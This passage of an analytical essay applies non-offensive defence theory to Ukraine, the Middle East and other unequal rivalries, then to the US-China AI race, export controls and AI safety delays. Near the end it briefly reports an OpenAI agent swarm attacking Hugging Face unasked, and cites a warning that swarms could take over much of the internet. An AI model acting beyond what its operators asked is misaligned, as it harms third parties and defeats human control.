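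Once the fighting began, Ukraine's defense of the north worked very well. Its troops had dispersed many aircraft and air defense units before the first strikes. They destroyed bridges and flooded the Irpin valley, which left the invaders with few usable roads. Drones and local residents helped find targets for the artillery. Russian columns ran short of fuel and supplies, and Russia withdrew from around Kyiv about five weeks after the invasion. The Project on Defense Alternatives claims that Ukraine's forces successfully used some of the main aspects of confidence-building defense. This is fair for the battle of Kyiv, although Ukraine also used a conventional Soviet-style army with hundreds of tanks. In the south near Crimea, where Ukraine's preparations were poor, Russian troops took Kherson within about a week.

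The odds against Ukraine are easy to overstate. Russia was a much larger country, but it invaded with between 150,000 and 190,000 troops, against about 200,000 in Ukraine's regular forces. Within three months, Ukraine had around 700,000 people under arms. North of Kyiv the attackers may have outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one at first, far beyond the planners' three-to-one rule, but they were too few across the whole country. Ukraine also depended on Western intelligence, money, ammunition and air defenses, so a purely self-reliant defense might not have survived a long war.

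The defender's advantage later helped Russia. In the summer of 2023 Ukrainian brigades with Western tanks attacked Russian minefields and trenches in the occupied south, and in the main sector they advanced less than 20 kilometers. Like the Egyptians in the Sinai in 1973, the Russians had dug in on land they had taken. Ukraine had recovered much of the Kharkiv region in September 2022 with a fast mobile attack, the kind of operation for which a spider-and-web defense needs its mobile units, but the Russian lines there were thin.

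Ukraine also stopped following anything like Møller's border rule. It sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and built long-range drones to strike refineries and air bases. A country under daily bombardment has good reasons to do this. If its army cannot expel the invader, attacking the invader's economy may be one of the few ways to end the assault.

### Armed neutrality and the peace talks

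Advocates of armed neutrality want Ukraine to stay out of NATO but keep an army strong enough to defeat another invasion. They argue that NATO's members have shown they will arm Ukraine but will not fight for it, so Ukraine would lose little by forgoing membership and would remove one of Russia's stated reasons for the war. In March 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for making Ukraine a "steel porcupine" that no invader could digest. The force she had in mind was similar, though she did not propose neutrality.

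Negotiators have mostly argued about how large that army should be. The table compares their ceilings with the SAS web, using Ukraine's internationally recognized territory.

| Proposal | Limit on Ukraine's troops | Troops per sq km |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, Istanbul talks, 2022 | 85,000 | 0.14 |
| Ukraine, Istanbul talks, 2022 | 250,000 | 0.41 |
| American draft, November 2025 | 600,000 | 1.0 |
| European counterproposal, November 2025 | 800,000 in peacetime | 1.3 |
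| SAS web for West Germany, for comparison | 265,000 active | 1.07 |

With 85,000 troops, Ukraine would have had one soldier for every seven square kilometers, too few even for a stronghold defense along such a long border. The 2025 ceilings come close to or exceed the German design, but Ukraine would have trouble paying for 800,000 soldiers without foreign money. None of the proposals put a similar limit on Russia's army, so negotiators were trying to settle only the Ukrainian defense side of Møller's inequality and not Russia's ability to attack.

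Russia and Ukraine also disagreed in 2022 about the range of Ukraine's missiles, which Russia wanted to limit to 40 kilometers and Ukraine to 280. A shorter range fits non-offensive defense better, but Russia would have kept missiles that could reach every Ukrainian city. Ukraine could reasonably give up its own long-range weapons only if Russia accepted limits too, or if someone else promised to retaliate.

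Critics of armed neutrality point out that Ukraine was already non-aligned when Russia took Crimea. They also doubt that Western governments would keep paying for a large Ukrainian army once the fighting stopped and other needs seemed more pressing. Russia, meanwhile, could rebuild its forces and choose when to attack. The advocates' best reply is that the alternatives depend on promises nobody has yet been willing to make. At Istanbul the two sides discussed guarantors for a neutral Ukraine, but Russia wanted all the guarantors, including itself, to agree before any could act.

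Ukraine and Russia had not reached a settlement by early December 2026. Averre (2026), in *Putin’s Ukraine peace plan*, reports that in November Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi returned to ideas from the draft treaties Russia issued before the invasion, which would have permanently excluded Ukraine from NATO. President Vladimir Putin also demanded all of the Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions, including land his army had not captured. Averre adds that Russia wants to restrict Ukraine's ability to resist in future. If Ukraine gave up the fortified towns in Donetsk, it would lose some of its best defensive ground just as it accepted limits on its army.

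The United States was pressing Ukraine to agree to a peace deal by January 2027, before the arrival of a new Congress that might support Ukraine more strongly, according to UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026). European governments prepared their own format for talks with Russia. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) lists separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, guarantees for Ukraine and the future of European security. Britain and France had offered to lead a force in Ukraine after a ceasefire, but Russia rejected the idea. Its 1993 doctrine had similarly treated foreign troops in a neighboring state as a military threat.

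## Why unequal power made the idea hard to use

The negotiators who bargained over the size of Ukraine's army put no similar limit on Russia's. Sverre Lodgaard, a Norwegian peace researcher, had worried about such unequal rivalries as early as 1993, when he was director of the UN research institute UNIDIR, which was planning a project on the Middle East.

### Conditions taken from Europe

The institute's project proposal, part of UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building in the Middle East* (1994), drew three conditions for NOD from Europe's experience: neither side wants to change the political order by force, both have about the same resources for military purposes, and the geography favors the defender, as mountains, rivers, forests and cities usually do. Ioannis Stivachtis later quoted these conditions from a paper by Lodgaard in the 1998 volume by Møller and colleagues.

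Lodgaard wanted states to have roughly equal resources because a small state has to worry if a large one departs even slightly from a defensive posture. NATO and the Warsaw Pact were close enough in strength that a few extra divisions on one side would not have decided a war, but the same number stationed next to Kuwait or Estonia could have decided one in days.

The condition about motives is harder to interpret, because non-offensive defense would be unnecessary if every state were content with the existing borders and knew that its neighbors were too. It is useful where states are content but cannot be sure that their neighbors are, which is the security dilemma. UNIDIR also pointed out that India and Pakistan had agreed on confidence-building measures although neither had clearly ruled out using force. A hotline can help two hostile governments avoid an accidental war, but giving up the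 means to attack requires much more trust.

The Middle East met none of the three conditions well. Some states still hoped to gain by force, resources varied widely between states, and much of the land was open desert. UNIDIR nevertheless saw no better course than to move toward defensive forces.

Stivachtis was much stricter. He wrote that any attempt to introduce NOD "cannot be taken seriously" until the region met four conditions. Every state had to accept the military status quo, recognize the others' sovereignty, and have enough money and social cohesion to run such a defense. All the outside powers also had to support the status quo.

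Møller agreed with Stivachtis about recognition, calling it a logical precondition for common security. He wanted the Arab states to sign peace treaties with Israel, and Israel to recognize a Palestinian state. The two disagreed more about resources. Stivachtis thought that retraining soldiers, building fixed defenses, storing supplies and organizing civilians would be too expensive for Egypt, Jordan or Syria. He also doubted that rulers who stayed in power by coercion, as in Iraq and Syria, could ask the whole population to take part in defense. Møller expected a defensive army to be cheaper, but he conceded the point about the Iraqi and Syrian rulers.

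Møller was nearly as doubtful about outside powers as Stivachtis was. He suspected that American talk of controlling the arms trade was partly a way to keep competitors out of the market. He also thought a ban among exporters alone would fail, since any seller who cheated could take the others' customers, so he wanted the buyers to join the agreement.

Stivachtis's conditions describe a region that has already settled its main quarrels, so they would have ruled out nearly every place where anyone might want NOD. Still, he identified a real gap in the argument, often made by advocates, that a state could adopt NOD without waiting for its rivals. He replied that neighbors could still bomb such a state from a distance, and it would have no means of hitting back. If it kept long-range weapons to retaliate, it would revive the fears that NOD was supposed to calm.

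### How much restraint the stronger side owes

A hypothetical calculation makes the condition about resources more precise. Suppose state A is R times as strong as state B, and a prepared defender can stop an attacking force three times its own strength. B is then safe only if A keeps at most 3/R of its strength usable for attack.

| A's strength compared with B's | Share A may keep usable for attack | Share A needs to defend itself against B | Extra strength B needs if A exceeds its limit by 5% of its forces |
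|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100% | 17% | None, because A has no limit to exceed |
| 5 times | 60% | 7% | 8% |
| 10 times | 30% | 3% | 17% |
| 20 times | 15% | 2% | 33% |

If A's army is no more than three times the size of B's, B can defend itself even if A's whole army is able to invade. Above that ratio, the share of its forces that A must make unable to attack rises quickly, reaching 70 percent at ten to one. B does not have to restrict its own forces to keep A safe, because a few percent of A's army could stop everything B has. A would therefore have to make all the changes, and in return would receive protection from a threat it could already handle.

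A stronger state that gave up offensive forces would still gain something indirectly, because its weaker neighbor would have less reason to buy missiles, seek nuclear weapons or invite in a foreign army. The Project on Defense Alternatives (PDA) had warned South Africa about reactions of this kind. But a defense minister can only guess at the weapons his neighbors would otherwise have bought, so this gain is harder to measure than the loss of his own brigades.

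Møller saw a more hopeful side to the same imbalance. A state with a large lead can risk taking the first step because a mistake will not destroy it. He argued that Iraq's defeat in 1991 had given Israel a "margin of error" that it had lacked before, and that Israel should use the opportunity while it lasted. Gorbachev had made his unilateral cuts from a position of great military strength. The calculation supports Møller's view that the stronger state can risk going first, but it gives that state little reason to do so.

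Small violations matter most when they come from the stronger side. If A outnumbered B twenty to one and exceeded its limit by one brigade in twenty, B would have to enlarge its army by a third to be safe again. Inspectors might miss the extra brigade or accept an innocent explanation for it. If B cheated by the same 5 percent, A would be barely less safe. B therefore needs much better inspections than A does.

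Iraq had about thirty times as many soldiers as Kuwait in 1990. By this rule, Kuwait would have been safe only if no more than about 48,000 of Iraq's 485,000 troops were able to invade. Iraq had ended an eight-year war with Iran only two years earlier, so it was very unlikely to have agreed to leave the other nine-tenths of its army unable to attack. If we use population as a crude measure of strength, Estonia would be safe only if no more than 3 percent of Russia's forces were able to invade.

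These figures exaggerate the problem in one way, because a large state can rarely send its whole army against one neighbor. But having other rivals also makes the limits harder to set. Møller noted that Syria had to be strong enough to hold off Israel or Iraq but too weak to defeat Jordan or Lebanon. He admitted that achieving this for every pair of states in a region might amount to "squaring the circle", so he wanted outside guarantees in addition to national defenses.

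### Why a war is harder to defend than a battle

The three-to-one rule describes an attack on one prepared position, but an attacker can choose which position to attack. Suppose B has ten brigades guarding ten sectors of its border, and A has twenty. A is only twice as strong overall, but it can leave one brigade opposite each of nine sectors, where its own troops have the defender's advantage, and attack the tenth with the remaining eleven, outnumbering B's brigade there eleven to one.

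B can keep some brigades in reserve, but that leaves fewer on the border, and the reserve has to reach the right sector before the line breaks. A surprise attack makes that less likely. Once A has broken through, B's troops may have to fight on ground they have not prepared. To recover lost territory, they have to attack, and A's troops can then dig in and have the defender's advantage.

A long war also favors the larger side. If A loses three soldiers for every one B loses, B still runs out first if A started with more than three times as many and is willing to keep fighting. A larger economy can also replace tanks and shells faster. The defender's advantage over a whole war may therefore be well below three. If it were 1.5, A's limits would fall from 3/R to 1.5/R. A could keep at most 75 percent of its strength usable for attack at two to one, and only 15 percent at ten to one.

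Good ground and thorough preparation can give the defender the advantage, as they did for the Israelis on the Golan in 1973. A spider-and-web defense can extend that advantage beyond the first battle, but it requires territorial depth and many soldiers, and the weaker state is often short of both.

### The rescuer's problem

A state that cannot stop its neighbor alone needs allies, and those allies may need to be able to attack. Suppose A is ten times as strong as B and accepts no limits, and an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. B has one unit of defending strength and needs about 3.3. Allies can supply the missing 2.3 units if they arrive and dig in before the invasion. If they arrive after A has occupied the country with its whole army and dug in, they need 30 units to drive it out, about thirteen times as many. A rescuer with better weapons may need fewer, as the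 coalition's air power showed in 1991, but helping early still requires far less force.

Purely defensive forces cannot rescue a neighbor. Stivachtis argued that non-offensive defense also makes alliances harder because it encourages each country to rely on its own forces, whereas allies have to plan together. He thought the Arab states were unlikely to give up the possibility of an alliance while Israel was militarily superior to each of them.

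Møller accepted that this was a "genuine dilemma" and hoped that his pooled forces would solve it. In practice, weak states looked for a single powerful guarantor. This protected them but threatened their rivals, because an army that can cross an ocean to liberate Kuwait or defend Seoul can also attack Iraq or North Korea. Iraq was much stronger than Kuwait but much weaker than the United States, so once the Americans had promised to protect Kuwait, Iraq had its own reason to want missiles and nuclear weapons. Stivachtis expected outside support to make the countries that received it more willing to adopt NOD and other countries less willing.

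The defensive support units that PDA proposed would frighten fewer neighbors. But they would be useful only if they arrived in time, so they would have to move early in a crisis or stay in the country permanently. A neighbor may object to permanent foreign troops, even defensive ones, as Russia did over Ukraine.

### A Swiss general and an Israeli colonel

Gustav Däniker, a retired Swiss major general, objected to NOD from a small country's point of view. He wrote in the 1998 volume that it assumed territorial depth, which Israel lacked, and required the victim to accept all the damage of a war on its own soil. The defender would also lose the ability to deter an attack by threatening the attacker's homeland.

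Däniker had debated several of the German proponents in person. The Swiss considered a Warsaw Pact thrust through central Switzerland the most serious danger. Däniker reports that East German archives later confirmed that there had been plans to cross Swiss territory. The Swiss army wanted tanks and combat aircraft so it could counterattack and recover lost ground, and it was prepared to operate a limited distance across the border. It doubted that infantry with new missiles could destroy thousands of armored vehicles.

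Møller could accept much of this, since he too allowed fierce counterattacks and wanted Israel to defend itself at the border. He and Däniker disagreed mainly about fighting beyond it. Däniker has the stronger case here, because a country much weaker than its neighbor can keep all its offensive strength without endangering the neighbor. The Swiss army had some reach beyond its border, but nobody in Bonn or Rome worried about a Swiss invasion. Under a strict rule of non-offense for both sides, the weaker state would give up its offensive strength and the stronger one would be hardly any safer.

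Däniker's historical examples are less convincing. He argued that Finland fought well against the Soviet Union in the winter of 1939–40 but lost territory because it had no force for a counterattack. But Finland kept its independence against a country with more than forty times its population, and a few more tank battalions would probably not have changed the peace terms. He also pointed out that Bosnian government infantry had failed against Serb forces with heavier weapons until NATO bombed the Serbs, and that a modern mechanized army had liberated Kuwait. These two cases show that a weak state may need a rescuer who can attack, but not that its own defense should have been more offensive.

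He also predicted that satellites, fast computer networks and precise long-range weapons would erase the front line and blur the distinction between attack and defense. Møller thought arms makers were promoting this "revolution" to sell weapons. In his view, the Gulf War showed only that overwhelming superiority is enough to win, especially when the weaker side does not fight back. Both were partly right. Because of missiles and drones, distance now protects cities and oil plants much less than it did. On the ground, however, Ukraine's failed offensive of 2023 suggests that well-prepared defenders can still stop modern armored brigades.

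Däniker's more fundamental objection was political. He thought NOD would work if governments already trusted each other, but would cause fear and distrust if they did not. Møller never claimed that new force structures could create peace, but he suggested a practical way to handle the dispute over who should go first. The Arab states wanted Israel to deal with its nuclear weapons and withdraw from occupied land first, while Israel wanted to start with peace and confidence building and leave nuclear talks until last. Møller proposed agreeing on the whole package at the start and ordering the steps so that each side gained something at every stage.

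Shmuel Limone, a retired colonel and analyst at Israel's defense ministry, proposed a compromise he called "less offensive defense". Israel would signal peaceful intentions, share more military information and make surprise attacks harder. If its neighbors did the same, it could reduce its forces, move them away from the borders, put more units in reserve and let others inspect the results. It would keep its mobility, advanced technology and ability to strike at long range.

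Limone based this partly on an Israeli army planning document about negotiations with Syria, which became public in June 1995. The planners wanted equal security for both countries at lower cost. They proposed buffer zones, a foreign military presence, and restricted areas free of weapons that could reach across the border. Inspectors on the ground would back up aircraft and electronic sensors. The planners acknowledged Syria's concern for Damascus and suggested that Syrian officers accompany UN inspectors on the Israeli side. Limone stressed that the planners had called the Syrians "colleagues" in a paper not meant for the public.

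This was a serious offer, and most of it overlaps with the disengagement and lower readiness that Møller recommended. But it left Israel with the air force that could bomb Damascus. Limone argued that giving back land would increase Israel's need for such weapons, because they would have to make up for the lost territory. Møller believed demilitarized zones and smaller Arab armies could make up for it instead. He suggested that Israel limit its fighter-bombers if the Arab states limited their missiles, though he thought Israel would give up more than it gained because the missile threat was exaggerated. Few Israelis would call that threat exaggerated after Iran's missile attacks in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

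Less offensive defense is a proposal one would expect from a militarily stronger state. It would make a sudden ground attack less likely, with moderate sacrifice by Israel, but would leave in place the Israeli superiority that worried Syria. Syria and Israel came close to a peace treaty in 2000 but could not agree on the border, so it never became clear whether Syria would have accepted the military terms.

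### The limits in the Sinai

The agreements between Egypt and Israel are the best evidence that limits on unequal forces can last. After the 1973 war, the two countries separated their armies in stages. According to UNIDIR, the 1974 agreement allowed each to fly reconnaissance aircraft up to a median line between the two forces with six hours' notice. Their 1979 peace treaty divided the Sinai and a narrow strip of Israel into four zones.

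| Zone | What the treaty allows |
|---|---|
| Western Sinai, near the Suez Canal | One Egyptian mechanized division with up to 22,000 troops and 230 tanks |
| Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions with up to 4,000 troops and light weapons |
| Eastern Sinai, near the border | Egyptian police and international observers |
| A strip a few kilometers wide inside Israel | Four Israeli infantry battalions with up to 4,000 troops and no tanks |

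Nearly all the restricted land is Egyptian. Egypt accepted this because Israel returned the whole Sinai, which Egypt had failed to recover by force. Israel gained a wide, thinly held desert between itself and the largest Arab army. The limits were unequal, but each country got something it badly wanted. Møller later recommended a similar arrangement for Israel and Syria.

The difference in strength was also smaller than it looks. In the mid-1990s Egypt had about 2.4 times as many active troops as Israel, but only 1.2 times as many when both had mobilized. Both ratios are below three, so by the simple calculation neither army had to become incapable of attack. Israel's main danger was an attack before its reservists arrived. An empty zone addresses this danger because Egyptian tanks would have to cross well over 100 kilometers of open desert in full view. At that distance an extra battalion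 in the Sinai could not quickly capture Tel Aviv, so small violations are also less dangerous.

The Sinai met most of the conditions that Lodgaard and Stivachtis set. Egypt and Israel recognized each other and had no further claims on each other's land. The United States gave both billions of dollars in military aid, and a multinational force with American troops monitored the limited-force zones. Israel also had nuclear weapons in reserve. With so many other favorable conditions, it is difficult to say how much the military limits contributed to the peace. They probably made the treaty easier for Israel to sign, because it could not have known in 1979 how later Egyptian presidents would behave.

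Egypt and Israel could also adjust the treaty's limits. After 2011, Israel allowed Egypt to exceed them by sending troops and heavy weapons to fight Islamist insurgents in the northern Sinai. In 2025, during the war in neighboring Gaza, Israeli officials complained about Egypt's military buildup in the Sinai, while Egypt insisted that it was respecting the treaty.

The Sinai is only a partial success for non-offensive defense, however. Egypt and Israel put distance between their forces, but neither country restructured its army, and both could still attack. Egypt bought more than 1,000 American M1 tanks and a large fleet of F-16 fighters, and Israel kept the most powerful air force in the region.

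Israel and Syria had a similar zone on the Golan from 1974, with UN observers but no peace treaty. American aircraft regularly photographed it with the consent of both sides. It lasted for fifty years, through wars in Lebanon and Syria. UNIDIR had warned that in the Middle East a change of regime could suddenly turn a friend into a foe. In December 2024 rebels overthrew the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, and Israel declared that the agreement had collapsed and moved troops into the buffer zone. Syria was by then far too weak to prevent the move or respond to it. Such a zone can last without friendly relations, but once one side becomes very weak, it depends on the other side's restraint.

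### Other explanations for the four regions

Unequal power was only one of the obstacles in southern Africa, the Persian Gulf, Korea and the former Soviet Union.

| Possible obstacle | Southern Africa | Persian Gulf | Korea | Post-Soviet states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal power | Very large, in South Africa's favor | Very large, between Iraq and the monarchies and between the US and Iran | Mixed: more troops in the North, more wealth and a stronger ally in the South | Extreme for the Baltic states, smaller for Ukraine |
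| Revisionist aims | Few after 1994 | Iraq in 1990 | Rival claims to the whole peninsula | Russia, openly from 2014 |
| Internal threats | Crime, and a mutiny in Lesotho | Rulers who feared their own armies | The North's fear of collapse | Civil wars in several states |
| Weak institutions | A divided SADC | A GCC without Iran or Iraq | No lasting forum | European agreements that Russia could ignore |
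| Outside guarantor | None | The United States | The United States, for the South | NATO for the Baltic states, none for Ukraine |
| Nuclear weapons | None after South Africa gave up its own | Iraqi and Iranian programs | North Korean weapons, tested from 2006 | Russian weapons, after Ukraine gave up those on its soil |
| Domestic support for NOD | Considerable in politics, weak among officers | Almost none | Little | Some under Gorbachev, little after 1993 |

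Revisionist aims explain the outbreak of wars better than unequal power does. Iraq had been far stronger than Kuwait for years before it invaded, and Russia was already much stronger than Ukraine when it promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994. Relative strength better explains what happened after the attack. Kuwait, with one-thirtieth of Iraq's soldiers, fell within two days. Ukraine, with more than a quarter of Russia's population and extensive Western help, kept most of its territory. A defensive army would have had a reasonable chance in Ukraine, but almost none in Kuwait without outside help.

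Inequality alone also cannot explain why Russia attacked Ukraine but not the much weaker Baltic states, which had NATO's guarantee. Weak states that could find a guarantor usually preferred one to a new kind of army, as the Gulf monarchies and the Baltic states did.

Unequal power makes it difficult to treat the obstacles as separate. Kuwait wanted American protection because it was weak. North Korea pursued nuclear weapons in good part because its conventional forces were weaker than those of the United States and South Korea. Unequal power therefore lay behind much of the harm that guarantors and nuclear weapons did to the prospects for non-offensive defense. Internal threats were a separate obstacle, since a Saudi king who feared a coup would have hesitated to create a large army of independent local units even if Iraq had been no stronger than Saudi Arabia.

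Weak institutions seem less important than unequal power. Europe had the world's best-developed arms control system, with inspections and agreed ceilings on tanks and aircraft, yet Russia stopped applying the CFE Treaty in 2007 and invaded Georgia the next year. A strong regional organization might have helped the small Gulf states coordinate, but it could hardly have made Iraq give up most of its army's ability to attack beyond its borders.

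Lack of domestic support is a more serious rival explanation. A few foreign researchers wrote most of the designs, and no influential group of politicians or officers in the Gulf or Korea argued for them. South Africa had such a group, and the Soviet Union under Gorbachev had scholars and a leader who wanted a more defensive army. Both cases count against any claim that strong states will not restrain themselves. Both governments wanted to save money and escape their predecessors' reputation, and neither was asking what security it would gain from a weaker neighbor.

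Southern Africa is the hardest case to explain by inequality alone. South Africa was far richer than all its SADC partners combined, yet southern Africa was the only one of the four regions where the principle of NOD became law. The end of apartheid had removed the main quarrel between South Africa and its neighbors before anyone designed forces around the idea. South Africa could promise a defensive posture because it had no enemy to worry about, and its neighbors needed the promise less than they had ten years earlier. When a new crisis arose in Lesotho, South Africa sent troops in despite the promise.

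Equal power was not enough for success either. NATO and the Warsaw Pact were roughly matched for decades, and NOD's advocates had been developing proposals for Europe since the 1970s, but neither alliance moved far toward these proposals until Gorbachev decided to end the confrontation. None of the four regions outside Europe had two evenly matched rivals without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, so nobody knows how NOD would have fared between such rivals.

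## What this suggests for AI rivalries between unequal powers

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence. The United States has about seven times as much computing power for AI, but its best models are only months ahead, an imbalance unlike any in the four regional rivalries. Both countries keep racing to build stronger models even as they voice concern about the risks, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). An American precaution against a Chinese lead can look to Beijing like a bid for dominance, so the rivalry is recognizably a security dilemma. The comparisons with Korea, the Gulf and the other regions are inferences from their history, and people who argue about AI policy have mostly not made them.

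### The gap in chips and the gap in models

Companies train and run AI models on specialized chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. "Compute" is the combined processing power of these chips. Most of the figures below come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates that the research group Epoch AI keeps updating. The last row comes from a British and American government test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

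| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Chip output in 2026, measured in compute | Nvidia: 100 | Huawei: under 4 |
| Size of a flagship data center | Colossus 2: 100 | Horinger: 7 |
| AI revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic: 100 | Six leading companies: about 10 |
| Score on the cyberattack test, July 2026 | 76.2% (average of top models) | 32.2% (Kimi K3) |

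Estimates of the gap between models are much smaller, but they vary. In July, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that China was six to eight months behind. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, only four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026) warned in November that the gap could reach nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the disagreement is over what to measure, since a model can be close behind in writing code but far behind in breaking into computers.

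Chinese companies have stayed close with so little compute partly by training on stronger models' answers and using smuggled or rented chips. In distillation, a developer puts hundreds of thousands or millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This reproduces part of the expensive training process at almost no cost. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Chinese companies also rented American chips in other countries, and the White House accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on banned chips in Thailand.

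A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, addresses this renting. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have supplied. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

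The early effects look substantial. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute. Its rival Z.AI has missed the planned date for its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. But in November Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches models three or four times the size, so scarcity may be leading Chinese engineers to build more efficient models.

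Middle powers are in a weaker position than China. The rule added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, none of which is America's rival in AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5 percent of the world's AI compute in 2031, and that all other countries outside the United States and China will together have about 11 percent. The free Chinese model Kimi K3 does not solve their problem, because it is too large for an ordinary computer and has to run on advanced chips, almost all of which are American.

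China's most obvious advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a huge expansion of its power supply that could help narrow the gap with the US. Chips are the tighter limit for now, though. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

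### Tools that both attack and repair

Møller thought it was a mistake to sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones, and AI that finds software flaws supports his view. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix such flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. An attacker could use the same ability to find flaws and would not need to repair them.

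A developer can still decide who gets a model first. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, gave its unreleased Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and to organizations that maintain widely used software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had a model as capable.

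This is the nearest AI equivalent of a defensive posture. The model has the same abilities whoever holds it, but defenders get access first, and the safeguards and monitoring favor them. The advantage is temporary. The joint government test put Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber ability. McGuire warns that users can easily strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the danger could become significant once such models match Mythos. Defenders may therefore have about six months to act on each advance. A large technology company can repair its software in that time, but many hospitals and water utilities will not have repaired theirs.

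Software is in one respect better suited to non-offensive defense than armies are. Repairing a flaw in software that both Americans and Chinese use protects both, whereas an Israeli fence makes Syria no safer. Each repair also weakens offense, because it closes a way in that either side's hackers might have used. But Chinese officials cannot see what else American agencies do with early access, and they may suspect that someone is keeping a list of the flaws in Chinese systems. Giving Chinese software maintainers access too would be more reassuring, but it would also give China a tool for attack.

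Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the preference for defense into a general program in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive. It aims to speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as secure software, early warning of epidemics, and better ventilation and filters against airborne disease. In an example close to the ideas of the European force designers, he attributed some of Switzerland's freedom to mountains that made the country hard to conquer.

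A weak country can follow Buterin's program alone, without its rival's cooperation. The program's limits resemble those of a web of light infantry. Defensive tools have to keep up with the strongest attacker, and a country that depends on foreign models may be unable to build them. Buterin accepts that defense may not be enough against a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

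A government that sincerely adopts a defensive policy for AI may also be unable to promise that its models will follow it. Military planners never had this problem, because an army designed for defense does not invade another country on its own initiative. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

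### What restraint costs the leader

In the four regions, the stronger state had to give up the most, but it could sometimes do so and keep its lead. South Africa could have made deep cuts and still outspent all its neighbors. America's lead in AI models is much smaller, and if an American company stopped work for six months, Chinese models might catch up.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", since American companies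 are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates a much smaller effect. Its median estimate, given by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Both assessments can be correct because they measure different things. A six-week delay may lose Anthropic customers and prestige, but its researchers keep working during it and can apply what they learn to the delayed model.

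Anthropic's other promise, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland expects that if the company did this throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would cause delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. His estimates are very uncertain. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new generation of models, whereas Anthropic delayed pretraining only once.

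The strongest argument for export controls is that they could give American companies time for this kind of restraint. If controls slow Chinese companies by six months, American ones can spend six more months on safety without losing the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It calls for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Since the United States probably cannot completely stop Chinese companies from copying models through distillation, McGuire would cut those companies off from the compute they need for the rest of the training process.

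Lifland thinks even a well-protected lead is too short. He doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and the American lead is shorter than that. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly as a signal to China, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Much of the dispute over China therefore depends on how long the technical work of safety research will take, which nobody yet knows.

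Lifland's plan is close to the gradualism that Møller favored for Korea. Amodei's plan is closer to Shmuel Limone's "less offensive defense" for Israel, since it would make the stronger side more careful but leave its superiority in place.

### Limits that would keep China behind

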